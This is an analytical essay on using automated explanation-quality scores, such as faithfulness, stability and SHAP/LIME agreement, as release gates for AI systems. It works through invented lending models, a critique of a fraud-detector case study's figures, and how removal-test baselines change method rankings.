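# Automated explanation scores as release criteria for AI systems, and what they prove about safety

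## What an explanation score measures and what a release decision needs to know

An explanation score is a number that software computes to rate an explanation of an AI system's output, without a person judging each case. Researchers developed these scores to compare explanation methods. Some proposals would also use them in a release gate, a rule that allows a system to be deployed only if it meets stated conditions. One condition would be that the system's explanation score clears a threshold. Most such gates exist only as proposals in preprints.

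People want explanations because the models are opaque. A neural network forms its own internal rules from data, and a person who reads its parameters learns almost nothing from them. *Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability* (Beaudouin, Bloch and colleagues, 2020) traces research on the problem to the expert systems of the 1970s, whose hand-written rules had become too complex for their users to follow. It dates the revival of this research to 2016, when deep learning, new European data-protection law and industrial safety work created a need for it. The paper distinguishes global explanations, which describe how a whole system works, from local explanations, which account for a single decision. For example, a regulator might want a global explanation of a bank's credit model, while an applicant whom the bank has just refused wants a local explanation of that decision.

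The most studied form of explanation is the attribution, which gives each input feature a number for its share in the output. A feature can be a column in a table, a patch of an image or a word. LIME and SHAP are two common attribution methods. LIME fits a simple model, such as a short linear formula, to the complex model's behaviour near one case. According to *Trustworthy AI in Digital Health* (2026), LIME uses the simple model that minimises the sum of two penalties, one for departing from the complex model near that case and one for being complicated. The weights in the simple formula are the attribution.

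SHAP uses a calculation from game theory. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, describe a closely related procedure that researchers at the US bank Wells Fargo proposed for explaining credit refusals. The software starts with an approved applicant's profile, switches groups of features one after another to the refused applicant's values, and records how much the model's output changes each time. Each change can depend on the earlier switches, so the software averages over every possible order. The averages add up to the difference between the model's outputs for the two applicants, and the groups with the largest shares become the stated reasons for refusal.

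Different explanation methods can produce conflicting attributions for the same output of the same model. People also tend to trust a prediction more when it comes with an explanation, often without examining the explanation closely. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025) gives both findings as reasons to measure the quality of explanations instead of assuming it.

### Four families of score

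Their review is the broadest survey of explanation scores to date. It covers 362 sources that each introduced a score or a variant of one. It groups their 400-odd metrics into 41 sets that work in similar ways, then sorts these sets by seven desirable properties. Two of the properties, computing time and whether a method yields any explanation for a given input, have little to do with safety. The other five fall into four families.

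Faithfulness, which many papers call "fidelity", is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model computes. It is the largest family, with 18 of the 41 groups aimed at it directly and three more in part. Stability is how little an explanation changes between repeated runs or similar inputs. Software can test it by changing an applicant's income by one per cent, recomputing the attribution and measuring the distance between the two versions. Complexity scores reward brevity, for instance by counting the features that receive any weight, on the theory that short explanations are easier to absorb.

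The remaining family of scores measures agreement with human judgement. People write down in advance what a good explanation should point to, such as the region of a photograph that contains the animal, and software compares each explanation with that answer. This measures plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation seems to people, whether or not it is faithful. Plausibility and faithfulness can differ greatly. Dembinsky and colleagues note that a truthful explanation of a model that reasons in an implausible way will score low against human annotations.

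The review also found that few metrics come with a clear threshold for a good explanation. Researchers comparing two methods only need to know which scored higher, but a release gate needs a threshold to decide whether a system passes.

The scores also do not replace tests with people. Stefanowski (2026), in *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data*, describes three standard ways to evaluate an explanation: experts use it in their real work, lay people use it on simplified tasks, or software computes a proxy without human participants. Software proxies dominate the literature. Stefanowski warns that an explanation can score well on them without being useful or even correct, and cites experiments in which explainers chosen for high fidelity failed to recover all the features that mattered. Stumpf, Teso and Daly (2025), in *Explainability in Focus*, report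 similar complaints from a research seminar at Dagstuhl, where one participant had counted nearly 250 proposed properties for evaluating explanations across 160 publications. The report distinguishes perceived understanding, which a questionnaire can capture, from actual understanding, which requires checking whether the person's picture of the model is accurate.

### How a removal test works

Most faithfulness scores assume that if a feature mattered to the output, removing it should change the output. The review draws on 75 sources for its group of tests that remove features in the order an explanation gives them, more than for any other purely faithfulness-based group.

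1. The software ranks the features by their attributions, usually with the most important first.
2. It replaces the top feature with a baseline, a stand-in value such as zero, random noise or, for an image, blur. It then replaces the next feature, and so on.
3. After each replacement it runs the model again and records how far the output has moved.
4. It combines the movements into a single number, often their average.

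An invented credit model puts an applicant's probability of default at 0.9, with an attribution of 0.4 for missed payments, 0.2 for existing debt and 0.1 for low income. Removing the features in that order lowers the output to 0.5, then 0.3, then 0.2. These are drops of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.7 from the original output, an average of about 0.57. An explanation that ranked the same features in reverse would produce drops of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.7, an average of about 0.37. The first ranking scores higher because the output falls sooner when features are removed in that order.

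Every step involves a choice. The choice of baseline has the most visible effect, because a different stand-in value can change which of two explanations scores higher. Removing features can also create inputs unlike anything in the training data, such as an applicant with a large mortgage and an income of zero. The model's response to such an applicant may be a poor guide to how it treats real ones.

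The choice of formula also matters. Shanklin and colleagues set out three well-known formulas. Here, *s*(*x*) is the strength of the model's support for its output on input *x*, and *R* is the set of features that an explanation picks out.

- Comprehensiveness is *s*(*x*) minus the model's support once *R* is gone. Higher is better, because the output should suffer without the important features.
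- Sufficiency is *s*(*x*) minus the model's support when only *R* remains. Lower is better, because the important features should carry the output alone.
- Infidelity applies to the full list of attributions, φ. The software perturbs the input by a random amount *I*, predicts the change in output as φ·*I*, and takes the average of (φ·*I* − [*s*(*x*) − *s*(*x* − *I*)])². Lower is better, and zero means that the attribution predicted every change exactly.

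Shanklin and colleagues prove that each pair of these can rank the same two explanations in opposite order. An invented lending model shows how this happens with comprehensiveness and sufficiency. It scores applications as *s* = 0.6 × max(*a*, *b*) + 0.4*c*, where *a* is a salary on a payslip, *b* is the same salary arriving in a bank account and *c* is a clean repayment record. An applicant has all three, so *s* = 1. One explanation names the payslip and another names the repayment record. Sufficiency favours the payslip, because keeping only the payslip gives a score of 0.6 and keeping only the record gives 0.4. Comprehensiveness favours the record, because deleting it lowers the score to 0.6, while deleting the payslip leaves the score at 1, since the bank deposits still prove the salary.

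Neither formula contains a mistake. Shanklin and colleagues argue that "faithful" is an incomplete requirement until someone settles whether readers may conclude that the output depends on the listed features or that those features are enough to produce it. They recommend choosing the formula according to the use and defending that choice openly.

Faithfulness metrics also give conflicting rankings when applied to working systems. *DocXEval* (2026), an evaluation of explanations for models that read documents, compared how these metrics ranked explanation methods across its data sets and models. One metric correlated moderately with others, at around 0.5 to 0.65, while two showed no correlation with the rest. A release criterion of "faithfulness above 0.8" therefore means very little unless it also specifies the formula, the baseline and the intended use.

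### From a score to a safety claim

Measurement theory, which developed in fields such as psychology and education, distinguishes reliability from validity. A measurement is reliable if it gives the same result when irrelevant choices change, and valid if it supports the conclusion that someone draws from it. A reliable measurement can still be invalid. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) points out that a benchmark can reproduce the same score every time while leaving out part of what it is supposed to measure. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, follows the educational-testing literature in attaching validity to a particular interpretation and use of the scores rather than to the test itself. An explanation score could therefore be valid for choosing between LIME and SHAP but invalid for deciding whether a bank may switch on a credit model. The relevant evidence for the bank's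 decision is whether the score predicts how the system performs once people rely on it, which *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) calls predictive criterion validity.

Organisations that approve risky products already have terms for how they make release decisions. An audit is a thorough examination of a system, or of the organisation that runs it, against stated criteria. Certification is a formal statement by a recognised body that a product meets set requirements. Conformity assessment, a term the EU AI Act also uses, is the procedure by which a provider shows that a product meets its legal requirements before sale. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Explanations can contribute to all of these as one item of evidence that somebody reads. Beaudouin and colleagues observed in 2020 that a customer may require explanations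 as part of safety validation, and that a safety-critical product cannot reach the market without its certificates.

To get from an explanation score to the conclusion that a system is safe enough to release, four inferences have to hold:

1. The score tracks faithfulness, so a high number means that the explanations match what the model computes.
2. A faithful explanation reveals the faults that matter for this use.
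3. People find those faults in the explanations and correct them.
4. The risk that remains after correction is acceptable.

Evidence for one step does not carry over to the next. For example, a study showing that faithful explanations help doctors catch errors would support the third step but not the first, because the metric might not have identified the faithful ones. Reynolds adds that separate studies may each be sound and still not support the whole argument when combined. One study might establish the first step for a bare image model on public data, and another the third step for radiologists using a finished product with a different display. The argument would still need evidence that the first result holds in the second setting. Reynolds gives a real example from law, where vendors advertised legal-research tools as free of hallucinations, meaning invented facts or citations, because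 of how they had built them. A preregistered evaluation later measured hallucinations on more than 17% of queries.

A minimum explanation score can reasonably be one requirement for release, since accuracy tests, security reviews and human oversight can supply the other evidence needed. But the score alone doesn't justify release, and including it among the requirements doesn't establish how much it adds to the other evidence.

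### A perfect score for a model that refuses people by postcode

What an explanation score measures can be very different from what a release decision needs to know. Suppose a lender's model computes a refusal score *f* = 0.2 + 0.6*p*, where *p* is 1 for applicants in one district and 0 for everyone else, and the lender refuses anyone who scores above 0.5. The application form also asks for income, but the model doesn't use it. A wealthy applicant in the district therefore scores 0.8 and is refused, while a penniless applicant outside it scores 0.2 and gets a loan.

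The attribution for the refused applicant is 0.6 for postcode and 0 for income. Replacing the postcode with a baseline of 0 lowers the output by 0.6, as the attribution predicts. Changing the income has no effect, also as predicted, and replacing both lowers the output by 0.6. Because the model is linear, the prediction matches the change in output for every perturbation, so infidelity is zero. This perfect agreement also scores 1 on Faithfulness Estimate, a metric that *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026) describes as running from −1 to 1.

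The other families of scores are little better at detecting the problem. Two applicants in the district whose incomes differ slightly receive identical attributions, so the stability score is perfect. The simplicity score is also perfect, because only one feature carries any weight. Agreement with human judgement might fall if the annotators had written that income should decide a loan, but it would rise if the software replaced the true explanation with a false one that named income.

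The faithfulness metric was right about the explanation. Dembinsky and colleagues leave fairness out of their review's list of desirable properties because it concerns the model's behaviour, not the quality of the explanation. The explanation is still useful, since anyone who reads "postcode 0.6, income 0" can see what the lender is doing. US credit law relies on that kind of reading. Creditors must give refused applicants the principal reasons, and those reasons must accurately describe the factors the creditor actually considered. Shanklin and colleagues recount that one purpose of this duty was to discourage discrimination, on the theory that lenders who have to state their reasons are less likely to discriminate. That works only if someone who knows what to object to reads the reasons. A gate that checks only the score misses the fault, because the score shows that the explanation is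 accurate but leaves out what it says.

A sound system can just as easily get a low explanation score. Suppose another lender uses *f* = 0.2 + 0.6 × max(*m*, *n*), where *m* and *n* are reports of a recent default from two independent credit agencies, and careful checks have found this a fair and accurate basis for refusal. An applicant with a default on both files gets an output of 0.8. The two reports have identical roles in the formula, so SHAP's averaging gives each of them 0.3. According to this attribution, removing either report alone should lower the output by 0.3, but the output does not change because the other report is still there. A test that removes one feature at a time will therefore give this explanation a low score, even though removing both reports together lowers the output by 0.6, exactly as predicted. Dembinsky and colleagues list redundant features among the known weaknesses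 of removal tests. Redundancy is often a virtue in safety work, since a decision that rests on two independent sources survives an error in one of them, so the test can penalize the better design.

### How much a pass should change anyone's mind

These two lenders are extreme cases, and a defender of gates could answer that scores might still be informative on average. Whether they are depends on how often safe systems pass and how often unsafe ones do.

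Suppose, using invented numbers, that other tests have made a regulator 90% confident that a system is safe, and that 80% of safe systems and 70% of unsafe systems pass the explanation gate. Out of 1,000 such systems, 900 are safe, of which 720 pass, and 100 are unsafe, of which 70 pass. Of the 790 that pass, 720 are safe, so a pass raises the regulator's confidence from 90% to about 91%. The gate also blocks 210 systems, 180 of which are safe.

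The effect of a pass on the regulator's confidence depends on the ratio between the pass rates of safe and unsafe systems, here 80% to 70%. If only 10% of unsafe systems had passed, the same 80% pass rate among safe ones would have raised the regulator's confidence to nearly 99%. To find the pass rate among unsafe systems, the designer of a gate has to run it on systems already known to be unsafe in the ways that matter for the intended use. Measuring how well the score tracks faithfulness cannot supply that rate, because an unsafe system can have faithful explanations.

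The ratio can also shrink once the gate is in use. Goodhart's law is that a measure tends to stop being a good measure when it becomes a target, and in experiments on text classifiers, researchers have raised explanation scores without changing the explanations. Dembinsky and colleagues see a related circularity in some existing methods, which optimise an explanation for a metric and then report that metric as evidence of quality. A developer who needs to clear a threshold has an incentive to do the same. If unsafe systems start passing as often as safe ones, at 80% each, a pass leaves the regulator's confidence at 90%, where it started.

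A high explanation score could even be evidence against a system's safety. One-variable rules like the postcode model score very well on faithfulness, stability and simplicity, while a model that weighs overlapping evidence can lose points for doing so. If unsafe systems passed 90% of the time and safe ones 80%, a regulator who was 90% confident that a system was safe should be only about 89% confident after learning that it passed.

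## A fraud detector with an explainability threshold

The October preprint *TRACE* (Pathak, 2026) specifies such a gate in enough detail for a reader to recompute its scores. The framework scores an AI system's explanations every week, sets a minimum for each decision and runs a daily pass/fail check inside the release pipeline, the software that tests new versions of a system and puts them into service. Pathak, the sole author, works independently and has a stake in the framework's adoption, having filed a provisional US patent application covering parts of it.

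The framework comes with a case study of a fraud detector, a neural network that handles 50,000 transactions a day at an unnamed financial firm. By Pathak's account, regulatory auditors asked why the system had refused one particular transaction. The team was running SHAP and LIME and could produce an explanation, but it could not show that the explanation met the required standard. Pathak calls the accumulated decisions with this problem "explainability debt".

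### How the score works

Each explanation gets a quality score between 0 and 1:

*Q* = 0.5 × confidence + 0.3 × agreement + 0.2 × stability

- Confidence is the share of the variation in the model's prediction that the eight most important SHAP features cover.
- Agreement is how similarly SHAP and LIME rank the top five features. Pathak uses Kendall's tau, which takes every pair of features and subtracts the proportion that the two methods put in opposite orders from the proportion they put in the same order. Five features make ten pairs, so matching on eight of them gives 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6.
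- Stability is how closely this week's SHAP explanations resemble last week's, for transactions of similar value from accounts of similar age.

Suppose a decision scores 0.9 for confidence, 0.6 for agreement and 0.95 for stability. The quality of its explanation is 0.45 + 0.18 + 0.19 = 0.82. The explanation passes the general threshold of 0.75 but would fail the 0.90 threshold for transactions above $10,000. Even with perfect confidence and stability, an explanation fails the higher threshold if SHAP and LIME disagree about the order of two pairs out of ten, because its quality is then only 0.88.

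Every week the software samples 500 decisions and computes the Explainability Debt Score, the share of them whose best available explanation scores below 0.75. The firm's upper limit was 0.25, and Pathak's benchmark for a well-governed system is below 0.05.

The daily check covers categories that the firm considers critical, such as transactions above $10,000. It samples 100 decisions from each category and passes only if every sampled decision reaches its category's threshold. If 99% of the decisions in a category reached the threshold, the check would still fail on about 63% of days. Pathak wants the check to be this strict, arguing that a system that cannot explain its riskiest decisions needs immediate attention.

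A failed check raises an alert. Another formula then combines the debt score, the daily check and the recent trend into a risk score. If that score is 1.0 or more, the critical decisions go to human reviewers. Pathak gives no values for the formula's weights, so another firm would have to choose its own. The remedies range from restricting what the system may decide, which takes effect at once, to replacing it with a model people can read directly, which takes months.

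### What weekly sampling can catch

An ordinary release test examines a system once, before customers use it. Pathak's scheme keeps sampling live decisions, and in the case study the debt score rose from 0.11 in launch week to 0.23 a year later. A sample of 500 has a margin of error of three or four percentage points, so a twelve-point rise is far too large to be chance. Pathak says accuracy held steady at 98.46% all year. If so, a team tracking only accuracy would have missed the change.

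The scheme also helped the engineers decide where to look for the problem. Pathak attributes 67% of the rise to one group of features, the number of transactions per account in 24 hours. Customers' habits no longer matched the training data, perhaps because digital payments had become more common since the pandemic. An engineer can respond by retraining one part of the model on current transactions.

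Scoring risky categories separately is a good idea too, and would be for almost any measure, because a satisfactory average can hide a category where most explanations fail. Those failures matter more when the transactions are large. The scheme also scores individual decisions, which the auditors had asked about.

The evidence for steady accuracy is weaker than it looks. Pathak reports accuracy on a held-out test set of 10,000 transactions, and an unchanged model always gets the same result on an unchanged test set. The paper does not explain how the firm re-measured accuracy on live transactions.

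The reported figures are also hard to reconcile. Legitimate transactions outnumbered fraudulent ones by 49 to 1 in the training data. The detector caught 98.95% of frauds, and 96.34% of its fraud alerts were correct. If fraud was equally rare in the test data, those two figures imply an accuracy of about 99.9%. The reported accuracy of 98.46% would require about a third of the test transactions to be fraudulent. The firm may have tested on a rebalanced set, but the paper does not mention one.

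### Checking the forecast against the table

Pathak's main claim is that the audit failure was predictable six months ahead. The method fits a straight line to past debt scores and extends it to the limit. According to the paper, the line was rising by 0.008 a week in week 26 and would have reached the limit in week 50, and the actual breach came at the audit in week 52. The third column below shows what the score would have been if it had risen at that rate from launch.

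| Week | Debt score reported | Debt score at +0.008 a week | Daily check above $10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.11 | 0.11 | pass |
| 13 | 0.14 | 0.21 | pass |
| 26 | 0.17 | 0.31 | pass |
| 39 | 0.20 | 0.41 | fail |
| 42 | 0.19 | 0.44 | fail |
| 52 (audit) | 0.23 | 0.52 | fail |

The score on audit day is 0.23, under the limit of 0.25, so on these figures there was no breach to predict. The true score is uncertain because of sampling error: a result of 0.23 from 500 decisions is compatible with anything from about 0.19 to 0.27. Pathak also reports that changing the formula's weights by 20% moves the debt score by less than 0.02 and takes this as a sign of robustness, but the audit-day score is only 0.02 below the limit.

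The slope is wrong as well. From week 1 to week 52 the reported score rises by 0.12, or about 0.0023 a week, less than a third of the stated 0.008. The paper gives only six of the weekly scores, so a short stretch before week 26 could have been steeper, but the forecast of week 50 doesn't follow from either rate. Starting from 0.17 in week 26, the score would reach 0.25 in week 36 at 0.008 a week, or around week 60 at 0.0023 a week.

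Pathak's other main finding is that 78% of the debt, or 0.18 of the 0.23, came from transactions above $10,000. These made up 12% of the volume and had a debt score of 0.62, so they would contribute only about 0.07 (12% of 0.62). To contribute 0.18, they would need a score of 1.5, which would mean that more than 100% of the decisions on them had failed.

The two scores are consistent only if the 0.62 for large transactions counts failures against the stricter threshold of 0.90, while the overall debt score of 0.23 uses 0.75. The firm oversampled large transactions, so they made up 200 of the 500 weekly decisions by design, and about 36 more would have turned up among the 300 drawn at random. If 62% of those 236 decisions failed, that makes about 146 failures, but a debt score of 0.23 allows only 115 in the entire sample.

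On that reading, the 78% depends heavily on how many large transactions the firm chose to sample. After correcting for the oversampling, about 13% of the firm's transactions would have fallen below the general threshold, instead of the 23% that Pathak reports. Large transactions would still have failed about four times as often as the rest, so the case for a separate check holds.

The table also has a column for explanation confidence, which rises from 0.14 to 0.29 over the year while the explanations are supposedly getting worse. These values cannot be averages of the confidence component in the formula. With an average of 0.14, at most 28% of decisions could reach a quality of 0.75 even with perfect agreement and stability, so the debt score in week 1 would be at least 0.72 instead of 0.11. Two smaller errors are that the text gives the week-39 debt score as 0.23 where the table has 0.20,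 and calls the rise "monotonic" although the score dips in week 42.

Any one of these could be a mistake in writing up real data. Together they leave the forecast, the part of the paper a firm would most want to buy, unsupported.

### What happened at the audit

The paper gives two conflicting accounts of the year. According to its opening pages, nobody was measuring the right thing, and the team discovered the problem only through months of forensic work after the auditors had left. According to its methods section, the firm installed the whole framework at launch, computed the debt score weekly and ran the check daily. The table supports the second account, with an alert in week 26, a failed check in week 39 and restrictions on the system by week 42.

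If the second account is right, the framework produced warnings, the firm applied one of the recommended remedies, and the audit still went badly. That would be useful evidence about how such gates work in practice, but Pathak doesn't discuss it. The daily check was failing on each of the last three dates in the table, while the detector remained in normal operation. The case study doesn't describe the check stopping a release.

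The audit is also hard to learn from because Pathak names no regulator, reports no formal finding, penalty or order, and identifies no customer harmed by a wrong refusal. The framework includes a monthly review in which experts say whether they find the explanations acceptable, but the paper gives no acceptance rate. That rate would have been the most direct evidence that the people who have to use the explanations find those scoring above 0.75 acceptable.

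The 23% of decisions said to miss the required standard therefore missed the firm's own threshold. The firm's compliance staff, outside lawyers, engineers and business managers chose that threshold, 0.75, over four weeks of consultation. Pathak says it reflects banking regulation but cites no rule containing a number, and misstates when the relevant EU duties begin. The paper leaves it to future research to compare debt scores with regulators' findings across many firms. Without that comparison, the threshold could as easily have been 0.65 or 0.85, and either would have given the same fraud detector a different amount of debt.

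### A quality score with no faithfulness test

In Pathak's formula, confidence measures how far a few features dominate the explanation, so it is closest to the complexity scores. Stability compares explanations with earlier ones. The formula includes no removal test or other direct test of faithfulness. The lender that refuses people by postcode would score close to 1, because postcode would consistently dominate its explanations.

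Agreement between SHAP and LIME doesn't prove that an explanation is correct, because both methods can make the same error. Pathak cites a 2020 experiment by Slack and colleagues, who built models that made biased predictions but led both methods to produce harmless-looking explanations. Agreement can also fall for reasons unrelated to the model. Pathak criticises LIME because its explanations change with the random seed, and says this flaw is built into the method. Yet 30% of the quality score depends on matching LIME's ranking, so some of the measured debt may be LIME's noise.

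Pathak leaves open whether an organisation could improve its debt score without improving its governance, but says agreement and stability are probably the components most exposed to gaming. The formula suggests some ways to do it. Because the software keeps the best explanation available for each decision, adding another explanation method can lower a firm's debt but never raise it. A model with only eight input features automatically gets full marks for confidence, since its top eight features are all it has. Cutting a model down to eight features might be a welcome simplification, but it might also improve the score while making the model worse at detecting fraud. The stability component favours models that don't change, so a retrained model that corrects a real fault could lose points in the week it goes live.

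The framework can still be useful as a monitor, because a sudden change in the debt score is a reason to investigate, whatever the score means in absolute terms. Using the score to permit or refuse a release requires much stronger evidence, and the case study covers only one system, with no independent judgement of whether that system was acceptable.

### Other gates in the release pipeline

The idea of putting an explanation threshold in a release pipeline is several years old. *ComplAI* (De, Panchanan and Gudipudi, 2022) describes software in which a product owner sets minimum scores for explainability, robustness, fairness, performance and resistance to drift (changes in the data over time). The pipeline lets only models that meet these minimums into production.

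The explainability score uses counterfactuals. For each case, the software looks for the smallest change to the input that would flip the decision, such as raising an applicant's income from $35,000 to $40,000. The score is higher when fewer features have to change. It therefore measures how short the explanation is, which is a poor guide to whether the model is any good. On a data set of vehicle prices, one model scored 93.65 out of 100 for explainability and 13 for performance, while another scored 93.36 for explainability and 82.84 for performance.

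De and colleagues' worked example is a loan model with an explainability score of 92.86%. It would have passed a release rule that required only 90% explainability, but they decided it was unfit for deployment. It performed very badly on applicants without a credit history and treated women, especially unmarried women, worse than men. Its fairness score was 72.5% for gender and 49.8% for gender and marital status combined.

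The software also averages the separate scores into a single trust score, which can hide the same kind of fault. Among four models for medical insurance, the one with the lowest fairness score, 63.06, had the highest trust score. Setting a minimum for each score avoids this, because a high explainability score can't offset a low fairness score. De and colleagues say the software was in use in-house, but they report no case in which it blocked a real release.

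A threshold can also determine whether to show someone an explanation, which is a smaller decision than whether to release the system. Different models can make the same prediction for different reasons. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026), a preprint from March, compares the SHAP attributions of five types of model trained on 24 data sets, in cases where all five agreed on the outcome. In 35.4% of the comparisons, the feature rankings had a correlation below 0.5. Attributions from tree-based models, which decide through a series of yes/no splits, tended to resemble each other and to differ from those of a linear model, which adds up weighted features.

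The paper's reliability score for a case is the average correlation between the attributions of every pair of models. Thackshanaramana recommends reporting the explanation with confidence if the score is above 0.7, adding a warning if it is between 0.5 and 0.7, and not treating any single explanation as definitive if it is below 0.5. In one example from COMPAS, a tool that US courts have used to predict reoffending, all five models rate a defendant as high-risk. The explanation for a tree-based model lists prior convictions as the main reason, while the explanation for the linear model lists age. The reliability score is 0.38, so the case goes to a human reviewer. The paper reports a correlation of 0.30 between those two models, but the correlation calculated from its printed weights is about 0.66.

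Held-out models agreed with the existing explanation 89.2% of the time when the score was above 0.7, and 34.1% when it was below 0.5. This is good evidence that the score predicts agreement between models. Thackshanaramana calls the score a heuristic with no formal guarantees and warns that the thresholds may not suit other settings.

Agreement between models is also the wrong thing to measure for some purposes. If a lender uses only the tree-based model, an applicant is entitled to know what that model relied on, even if four unused models would have relied on something else. Readers shouldn't treat an explanation with a low reliability score as a fact about the world, but the score is a poor reason to withhold a true account of the decision.

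*Ethical and Explainable AI in Reusable MLOps Pipelines* (Hossain, Khan and colleagues, March 2026) describes a pipeline that blocks a model's deployment if its flagging rates or error rates for men and women differ by more than 0.05. The pipeline saves SHAP and LIME explanations with each model for people to consult, but it sets no minimum explanation score, so the explanations can't block deployment. In a test on models that predict heart disease, the first model failed because its flagging rates for men and women differed by 0.31. Reweighting the training data cut the gap to 0.04 and lowered accuracy from 88% to 86%.

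This arrangement is more defensible because the blocking condition measures a harm the developers want to prevent, but it still depends on someone enforcing the limit. In one passage, Hossain and colleagues describe a production gap of 0.07 as compliant, although their own limit is 0.05.

Most of these designs do not address how often a gate makes the wrong decision. In *Building the Ethical AI Framework of the Future*, Catapang (2026) proposes a set of gates for performance, legal compliance and environmental impact. The paper also includes a plan, fixed in advance, for measuring how often the gates block safe systems and let risky ones through. It has no results yet.

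*AGO AI Quality Gate* (Zeloni, Lo Conte and colleagues, October 2026) comes closest to supplying such rates, for a gate that an Italian consulting firm uses with its clients. The gate evaluates systems that retrieve documents and then write an answer from them. A language model scores whether each answer is grounded in the retrieved text. The score measures the answer rather than an explanation of how the system produced it, but the rules for using it would also apply to explanation scores.

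Each metric runs in one of three modes. In observe mode, it appears in the report but affects nothing. In review mode, a failure sends the case to a person, and in block mode, a failure stops the release. Missing evidence never counts as a pass. A metric that relies on the judge starts in review mode and can move to block mode only after the firm compares the judge with human labels, normally on at least 100 cases from the client's own field. Changing the judge model cancels the approval for block mode.

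Zeloni and colleagues show why the comparison with people is necessary. They gave two judges the same 1,200 answers from a public benchmark. The cheaper judge always returned correctly formatted scores with plausible reasons, so nothing in its output revealed that it could barely tell grounded answers from ungrounded ones. Given one of each, it would score the grounded answer higher about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The stronger judge would do so 78% of the time overall, ranging from 62% on legal contracts to 88% on its best data set.

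They also simulated the statistical part of the gate, which compares a new version of a system with the old one. With 200 test cases and strict settings, it passed 76.2% of versions that were no worse and 22.2% of versions whose success rate had dropped by five points. With 20 cases, the figures were 51.4% and 33.0%. A pass based on 20 cases is weak evidence, since a worse version passes almost two-thirds as often as an unchanged one. The simulations used invented success rates, and the paper omits the real decisions because of client confidentiality.

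None of these six papers documents an organisation refusing to release a system because its explanations scored too low. Under the rules Zeloni and colleagues apply to their judge, Pathak's quality score could not yet block a release. Someone would first have to collect expert judgements of the fraud detector's explanations and check whether the experts accepted those scoring above 0.75 and rejected the rest.

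## An image classifier whose explanation ranking changed with the test settings

Pathak's formula does not directly test faithfulness. Even if a firm added such a test, the result can depend on how the tester sets it up. *From Flexibility to Manipulation* (Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström, 2024) demonstrated this on a small neural network that classifies handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection of 28-by-28-pixel images.

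They compared three ways of explaining the network's answers. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) divides the output backwards through the network, layer by layer, until every pixel has a share. Saliency measures how sharply the output responds to a tiny change in each pixel. Kernel SHAP estimates SHAP's shares from a sample of feature combinations instead of all of them.

The researchers ran an ordinary removal test on 1,000 images, replacing 28 pixels at a time. The score is the area under the curve of the network's support for its original answer, so a lower score is better.

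They then changed one setting, the baseline that replaced the pixels. The table adds an invented release rule that requires a score below 20.

| Explanation method | Score with random noise | Below 20? | Score with blur | Below 20? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | 25.19 | fail | 19.31 | pass |
| Saliency | 20.23 | fail | 22.96 | fail |
| Kernel SHAP | 23.94 | fail | 24.87 | fail |

Saliency ranks first when the baseline is noise, and LRP ranks first when it is blur. LRP misses the pass mark by five points with noise but clears it with blur, although the network and the explanations are the same. If the pass mark were 20.5, only Saliency would pass with noise and only LRP would pass with blur. Researchers commonly use both baselines, so a tester could choose either without having to justify it.

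### Four choices and no answer key

The baseline is one of four settings that Wickstrøm and colleagues say a tester has to choose. Several baselines are reasonable, but some are plainly unsuitable. Black is a poor choice for MNIST, for example, because the background is already black and replacing it with black changes nothing.

The tester also chooses how many pixels to remove at each step. Removing them one by one requires running the network 784 times per image, and the network's output can change erratically when a single pixel changes. Removing many pixels at once is faster but gives a coarse curve.

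Then the tester has to turn the curve into a number. One common approach is to take the area under it, which depends only on the order in which the pixels are removed. The other is to correlate the network's output with the attributions of the removed parts, so the sizes of the attributions matter too. Finally, different explanation methods produce attributions on very different scales, so the tester may first normalise them in one of several ways.

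People normally check a measuring instrument on an object whose measurements they already know. Nobody knows which pixels the digit network used, so there is nothing to check noise and blur against. Researchers mostly copy their settings from earlier papers, and those settings differ from paper to paper.

To find out how far a tester could exploit this freedom, Wickstrøm and colleagues tried 18 combinations of three part sizes, three baselines, and attributions with or without normalisation. Choosing the lowest-scoring combination for each method cut LRP's score from 25.20 to 7.86, Saliency's from 20.23 to 6.80 and Kernel SHAP's from 23.94 to 8.01, so all three would pass easily.

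Some of that improvement seems to come from how the scores were calculated. With 784 pixels, the test takes 56 steps if it removes 14 pixels at a time, 28 if it removes 28, and 14 if it removes 56. In one of the paper's other comparisons, LRP, Saliency and Kernel SHAP score 51.41, 41.57 and 49.25, almost exactly double their scores with noise in the table above. In another, they score 12.07, 9.72 and 11.53, almost exactly half. This would happen if the software summed the network's outputs over all the steps without dividing by the number of steps.

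The paper doesn't list the settings beside those scores, so this is an inference. If it is right, LRP fails the pass mark of 20 with small parts and clears it with large ones, on essentially the same curve. With only 14 steps and an output that can't exceed 1, even an explanation that ranked the pixels at random would pass. Dividing by the number of steps would fix this, but the ranking would still change between noise and blur, because those two tests differed only in their baseline.

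The ranking also changed on data other than digits. On a set of chest X-rays for detecting pneumonia, the researchers found settings that put each of the three methods first. Two of the methods led by less than half a point on 500 images, and the paper gives no margin of error for those leads. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, Saliency ranked first in every comparison they published. How much a tester can change the ranking therefore varies between data sets, and a firm won't know how much until it tries several settings.

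### Inputs the network has never seen

Removal tests also produce inputs unlike the training data, which helps explain why the baseline matters so much. If the network's support for its answer falls when noise covers half a digit, the network may have lost the information it was relying on, or it may be reacting to an unfamiliar image. The usual test continues until it has replaced every pixel, so a large part of the curve comes from images that are mostly noise. Stopping as soon as the network changes its answer would avoid the noisiest images, but it adds another setting to choose.

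Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) studied the problem on larger networks in *Back to the Baseline*, a manuscript they posted in December 2025. They scored more than 15 attribution methods on over 2,000 ImageNet photographs, using baselines that included noise, a single value and shuffled pixels. The ranking of the methods changed greatly with the baseline for both a standard image network and a newer transformer model.

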